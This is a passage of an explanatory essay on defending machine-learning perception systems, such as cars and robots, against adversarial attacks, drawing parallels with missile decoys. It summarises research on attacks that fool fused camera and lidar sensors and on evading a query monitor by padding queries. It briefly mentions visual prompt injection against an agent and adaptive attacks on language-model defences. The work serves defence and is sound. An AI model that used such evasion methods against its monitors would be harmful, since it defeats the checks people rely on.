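Missile designers countered flares by adding rejection rules fitted to known decoys, adding second detectors, and producing new versions when the decoys changed. Developers of learned systems can do all of this. They can also design a car or robot to slow down, stop or ask a person, which a missile in flight mostly cannot do.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it, so that it learns to answer correctly on altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. An attacker looks for the change d to a picture x that raises the loss L most, within a bound ε. The developer looks for the parameters θ that make this worst loss as small as possible, on average over the training pictures and their correct labels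 y:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over d of L(x + d, θ, y) ], where no element of d is larger than ε

In practice, a program computes an attack on the current network for each batch of pictures, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the network gets the attacked pictures right.

In the earlier example of dogs and cats, ear shape measured +1 for dogs and fine texture +0.05, and an attacker could shift each measure by 0.1. Suppose a model multiplies ear shape by a weight u and texture by a weight v, then adds the results to get a score, with a high score meaning "dog". An unaltered dog scores u + 0.05v, so raising either weight helps in ordinary training. After the most damaging alteration, the dog scores 0.9u − 0.05v, so raising v lowers the score. Adversarial training therefore leads the model to ignore texture, so it loses a measure that would have identified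 a dog whose ears are out of view.

If the loss in the formula stays small for every change within the bound, no attack within the bound can work. But for a deep network, nobody can calculate exactly which change to a picture raises the loss most. Mądry and colleagues searched for it in many small steps, starting from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the searches all ended at similar losses. This suggests, but does not prove, that the search comes close to the worst case. Their best network for the CIFAR-10 photographs classified 46 per cent of them correctly under attack.

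Results have improved since, but adversarial training still reduces ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. The table gives the average drop in accuracy for models that have a published ordinary version of exactly the same design, and the scores of the most resistant model overall. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

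| Pictures, and largest change in steps out of 255 | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Most resistant model, unaltered pictures | Most resistant model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest of these models is from 2024, so better ones may exist. More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that the methods of the time would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human resistance on CIFAR-10.

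Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The average adversarially trained model for CIFAR-10 classifies 53 per cent of pictures correctly under attack, while an ordinary one gets almost none right. If the training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 8 percentage points, the ordinary model still makes fewer mistakes overall unless attackers alter more than about one picture in eight. That calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A developer who cares mainly about stop signs might accept the lower accuracy even if attacks were much rarer.

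Object detectors have lost less accuracy when trained on attacked images. Winter and colleagues retrained the detector YOLOv3 on pictures altered by different attacks. One attack disrupts both where the detector locates objects and how it labels them, while another mainly changes the labels.

| Pictures used for retraining | Score, unaltered pictures | Score, location-and-label attack | Score, strong label attack |
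|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| Location-and-label attack | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| Strong label attack | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Three-quarters the first attack, one-quarter the second | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Retraining on the location-and-label attack lowered scores on unaltered pictures by 2.3 points and raised them under that attack by about 61. But a detector retrained on only one attack was clearly weaker against the other. Winter and colleagues tested the retrained detectors with the same set of attacks they had used before, so the scores give little evidence of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who studies them and designs a new attack. Their benchmark did not include patches or physical attacks.

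Adversarial training's closest counterpart in seekers is a rejection rule that engineers fit to test flares, like the AIM-9P's. The training is more thorough, because a program searches for the worst attack within a bound, while the missile's designers worked with the flares they had. Outside the bound, this advantage may disappear. A model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel has not been trained on bright stickers, and adding stickers to the training leaves the same problem with other kinds of attack. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) warns that defences against adversarial patches are vulnerable to kinds of patch they were not developed against.

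### Adding a second sensor

Sensor fusion combines readings from several kinds of sensor to detect and identify objects. The Stinger's seeker used an ultraviolet detector alongside its infrared one, which helped because flares imitated aircraft only in the infrared. A second sensor adds independent evidence when it isn't affected by whatever misleads the first. For example, a printed patch changes a camera's image but not the distance that radar measures.

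The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as the sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker can fool each of two sensors half the time, independently. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker must fool both to hide an obstacle, which works 25 per cent of the time, but need only fool one to fake an obstacle, which works 75 per cent of the time. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, hiding works 75 per cent of the time and faking works 25 per cent. A designer with two sensors therefore has to decide which error is worse. A majority vote among three sensors can reduce both errors, but only if most of the sensors are usually right, and RAND found that two of the three were wrong in the Uber crash.

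In many current systems, a trained network merges the sensors' measurements at an intermediate stage instead of taking a vote, and the designers may not know how much it relies on each sensor. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, measured this reliance in five systems that combine a camera with radar. They used recorded drives and disturbed one sensor at a time. They simulated blur and an extra lens in front of the camera, and they removed radar readings, added false ones or falsified the distances.

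Sound waves aimed at a camera's stabiliser can blur its images. The strongest vertical blur lowered both object detectors' scores by about 25 per cent, while removing 70 per cent of the radar readings lowered them by less than 3 per cent. The difference was larger for systems that estimate distance. In the worst-affected system, blur made the average error five times as large, although the radar was still measuring distance correctly. No radar attack raised that system's average error by more than 14 per cent.

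The systems resist interference with the radar largely because they rely on it so little. Zhou and colleagues explain that the camera usually proposes the objects, and the system then keeps only the radar readings that match a proposal. This filters out false radar readings, but it also means that radar can do little for a pedestrian the camera has missed, so a buyer who counted sensors would overestimate the protection.

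A second sensor is no longer an independent check when one attack can fool both. Stickers change an object's colours, which lidar hardly registers, but a change of shape affects both the lidar's measurements and the camera's picture. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used this to design objects such as a traffic cone that looked slightly worn. A program adjusted the cone's surface until driving software that combined both sensors no longer detected it. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time across three types of object and the fusion methods of two openly available driving systems.

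Cao and colleagues also 3D-printed objects. In 107 of 108 scans, a lidar on a real vehicle failed to detect one of them, and in a miniature scene the camera and lidar together missed it at 85 to 90 per cent of positions. In 100 simulated drives, a car running one of the systems hit the altered cone every time and never hit a normal one. The researchers had white-box knowledge of the software, though objects made for one fusion method also worked against others about 75 per cent of the time.

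Most of the 48 studies covered by *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on vehicles, attack a single sensor. *SoK* also simulates a combined attack with an infrared laser and false lidar pulses, which produced objects that both sensors appeared to confirm. Agreement between sensors is therefore good evidence only when they are hard to fool together. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) makes the same point about a check that compares radio messages from other vehicles with a car's own sensors. It recommends sensors that an attacker would have to attack by separate means, or hardware that can prove nobody has tampered with a reading.

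The same test applies to the Stinger, because a decoy with the right appearance in both the infrared and the ultraviolet would remove the advantage of its second detector. Whether such a decoy is practical depends on chemistry and cost. Cao and colleagues used a 3D printer to make an object that deceived both cameras and lidar.

### Noticing trouble and falling back

A system can respond sensibly to an attack without knowing the right answer if it detects that its own answer is doubtful. An early seeker could at best hold its course when its detector saturated. A missile that compares the ground with a stored picture may abort if nothing matches. Of the four defences, this one draws least on missile design, because a missile chasing an aircraft cannot pause to look again or consult a person.

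One way to detect an attack or a fault is to look for contradictions. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares two programs that analyse the same picture, one that draws boxes around objects and one that marks which pixels belong to each object. If the first draws a box around a pedestrian and the second marks nobody there, something is wrong with the picture or with one of the programs. *AD²* (2026) looks for contradictions across space and time instead, so it also works on driving systems that turn camera pictures directly into steering and produce no boxes to compare.

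Online services can also watch for repeated attempts, because attackers usually have to try many pictures. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues attacked a small CIFAR-10 classifier 100 times with each of two methods, and every attack eventually found a picture that fooled it. They then added a monitor called Blacklight, which remembers the last 50 pictures and raises an alarm when a new one nearly matches one of them. The table shows how many attacks still succeeded before the alarm.

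| Classifier, with the monitor running | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 41 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Adversarial training | 7 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The two defences worked better together because adversarial training, although it did not stop the attacks, made attackers try more pictures, which gave the monitor more chances to catch them. The monitor raised no false alarms on three collections of ordinary pictures and recorded speech, the largest with more than 117,000 items.

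Attackers can evade the monitor. When Eykholt and colleagues inserted enough unrelated pictures between attempts, the earlier attempts dropped out of the monitor's memory and nearly every attack succeeded, though the attacks took many more attempts. An attacker can also develop the picture on a substitute model, which the service can't monitor. Someone who puts a printed patch beside a road has done all the searching beforehand. A car's camera also sends nearly identical pictures many times a second, so this monitor would probably raise false alarms almost constantly.

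False alarms are a problem for every detector that triggers a fallback. Suppose attackers interfere with 1 trip in 10,000, and an alarm catches 90 per cent of these attacks but also goes off on 1 per cent of normal trips. Over 10,000 trips, it will give about 100 false alarms and catch about one attack. A driver who stops for nothing that often will start to ignore the alarm, or the manufacturer will make it less sensitive.

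The fallback can also fail. Automatic emergency braking can serve as a backup because it may use radar or ultrasound, but Cao and colleagues cite a study in which popular cars with such systems failed to avoid crashes 60 per cent of the time. They add that a car that does stop may be hit from behind. Stopping is safer for a warehouse robot than for a car on a motorway, and a drone that stops may fall. Zhou and colleagues recommend "graceful failover", in which a vehicle shifts to the undamaged sensor or limits what it does. They did not test this, and there is much more published evidence on detecting attacks than on what happens afterwards.

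A machine that stops whenever it detects a possible attack gives attackers a reliable way to stop it. Stopping a delivery robot may be all an attacker wants. Slowing down is a better first response than stopping where the machine can still gather information, for instance by approaching a doubtful obstacle at walking pace. When a machine asks a person for help, that person needs evidence unaltered by the attack. For example, they need to see the amount on the payment form itself rather than the agent's summary of a page that may contain visual prompt injection.

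### Updating after a failure

Developers can repair a model by adding the new attack to its training data, retraining it and distributing the update. Missile and jammer makers have a slower version of this process. The US Army had to rush physical equipment onto its helicopters before the Gulf War, whereas a car maker can update thousands of vehicles overnight once the new software is ready.

Winter and colleagues' results suggest that such repairs can work without undoing earlier ones. A detector trained only on the location-and-label attack scored 53.5 against the strong label attack. When a quarter of the retraining pictures came from the label attack instead, that score rose to 64.8, while the score against the original attack fell by only 0.2. A detector trained on the label attack alone was about 20 points weaker against the original attack, so developers should keep old attacks in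 the training data when they add a new one.

However, the repair covers an attack that has already happened, and the attacker can switch to a new one. Suppose developers need 5 days to repair a model after each new trick, and attackers need 10 days to find the next trick after each repair. The model is then vulnerable for 5 days out of every 15, or a third of the time. If the repair takes 50 days, it is vulnerable for 50 days out of every 60. If attackers need only one day, perhaps because they only have to repaint a truck, even a 5-day repair leaves the model vulnerable for five-sixths of the time.

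The share depends on how hard the next trick is to find as well as how quickly repairs are made. White makes this point about missiles and countermeasures, arguing that the time and cost of each step matter more than who is ahead today. If a repair blocks one printed pattern, the attacker can run a computer program again to find another, but a repair that makes the system check for a solid object by radar may force the attacker to start again with different equipment.

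Researchers increasingly treat adaptability as a design goal. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews work on "continual adaptive robustness", the idea that a defence should keep adjusting to new types of attack. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score 30 published defences for autonomous systems on how well they adapt to new threats, as well as on speed, resource use and how easily people can understand their decisions.

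### Why defences need adaptive attacks

A defence can pass every test with known attacks and still fail against an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Testing a seeker against adaptive attacks would mean giving its plans to a team of decoy makers and asking them to defeat it.

A defence for a learned system can pass such tests merely by disrupting the attacker's calculations. Suppose it rounds every pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so standard attacks fail because they can't calculate which changes would help. The network still makes the same mistakes, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating how to alter the picture, then make the changes large enough to remain after rounding.

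Eykholt and colleagues report that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in 2018 that most of the proposed defences they examined hid the useful directions in some such way, and that attackers could get round them with little effort. This line of work, which includes a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks, made researchers sceptical of new defences. Also in 2020, Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published defences against a fixed set of four strong attacks. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), 48 did worse than their inventors had reported. Accuracy under attack was more than 10 percentage points lower than reported for 13 of them, and more than 30 points lower for eight. The attacks were not adapted to each defence, so the true scores may have been lower still.

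In 2025, re-tests of defences for language models and agents gave similar results. Defences that had stopped a fixed list of attacks often failed once attackers could adapt to them.

*AD²* counters that adaptive attacks on a detector may need too much computation to be practical against a real-time system. That is a fair point about an attacker who has to alter each video frame as it arrives, but it does not apply to a printed pattern, which the attacker can spend a month computing before the car drives past.

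### Judging the whole system

Eykholt and colleagues think the demand for adaptive attacks has gone too far. Researchers typically give the attacker the model, full knowledge of its defences and unlimited attempts, and reject any defence that is not nearly perfect. In their view, this leaves out most of what protects a real system, including passwords, limits on attempts and people who read the logs. They counted 21 papers on such attacks at two leading security conferences in 2023, and only four on defences.

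Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a published attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records, in which a doctor or nurse makes extra requests to disguise the improper one. In the more realistic version, the attacker knows only part of a week's requests. They calculate that even 30 per cent would be almost 25,000 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week and have to infer the rest. The attacker also has to get hold of the detection model without the IT department noticing. An employee who could do all this would have easier ways to read the records.

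Cases from outside the laboratory partly support these defences. In one study of a system for detecting fraudulent web pages, the attackers who got past it had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and none had used a published optimised attack. In another case, an email-screening company attached its model's scores to messages. Researchers collected enough scores to build a substitute model, then designed messages that the company's model let through. Removing the scores would have been a simple defence, but testing the model alone would not have revealed the need for it.

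Supporters of worst-case tests reply that these tests find weaknesses before attackers do. The computer scientist Battista Biggio told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that white-box tests show the worst case and that he expects systems to be more secure when attackers know less. Secrets can also leak without warning. Eykholt and colleagues describe a configuration error at the face-recognition company Clearview AI that exposed source code and passwords to the public. Anyone who found them could have downloaded the company's models and attacked them at leisure. Enemies also obtain military equipment, such as the Sidewinder missile that lodged in the wing of a Chinese fighter.

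A developer needs both kinds of test. A worst-case test of the model estimates how much protection remains after everything around it has failed. A test of the whole system estimates how likely such a failure is and what harm would follow. Eykholt and colleagues expect whole-system tests to make most attacks look less serious, and they are probably right about online services. For machines that move, these tests can make an attack look more serious. Cao and colleagues found that software missed their cone, and the simulated drives also showed that nothing later in the system prevented the crash.

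The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations in 2025, which *Auto-ART* treats as authoritative. A shared vocabulary lets testers state which attacks a result covers, but it doesn't show whether a defence works. DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested different defences in regular challenges through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. One approach was to use several sensors and check that their readings agreed with each other and with what is known about the world.

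The programme's managers did not promise a guarantee, despite its name. Bruce Draper, who was running the programme when Communications of the ACM interviewed him, said it was "very likely that there may be no silver bullet". He wanted to make systems very difficult to deceive, as one layer of security among several. Biggio said that the field, unlike encryption, had no theoretical guarantee of how long a system can hold out against an attacker. A later DARPA programme, SABER, deals with complete systems and aims to build a team of specialists who attack AI-enabled military vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions, before an opponent does.
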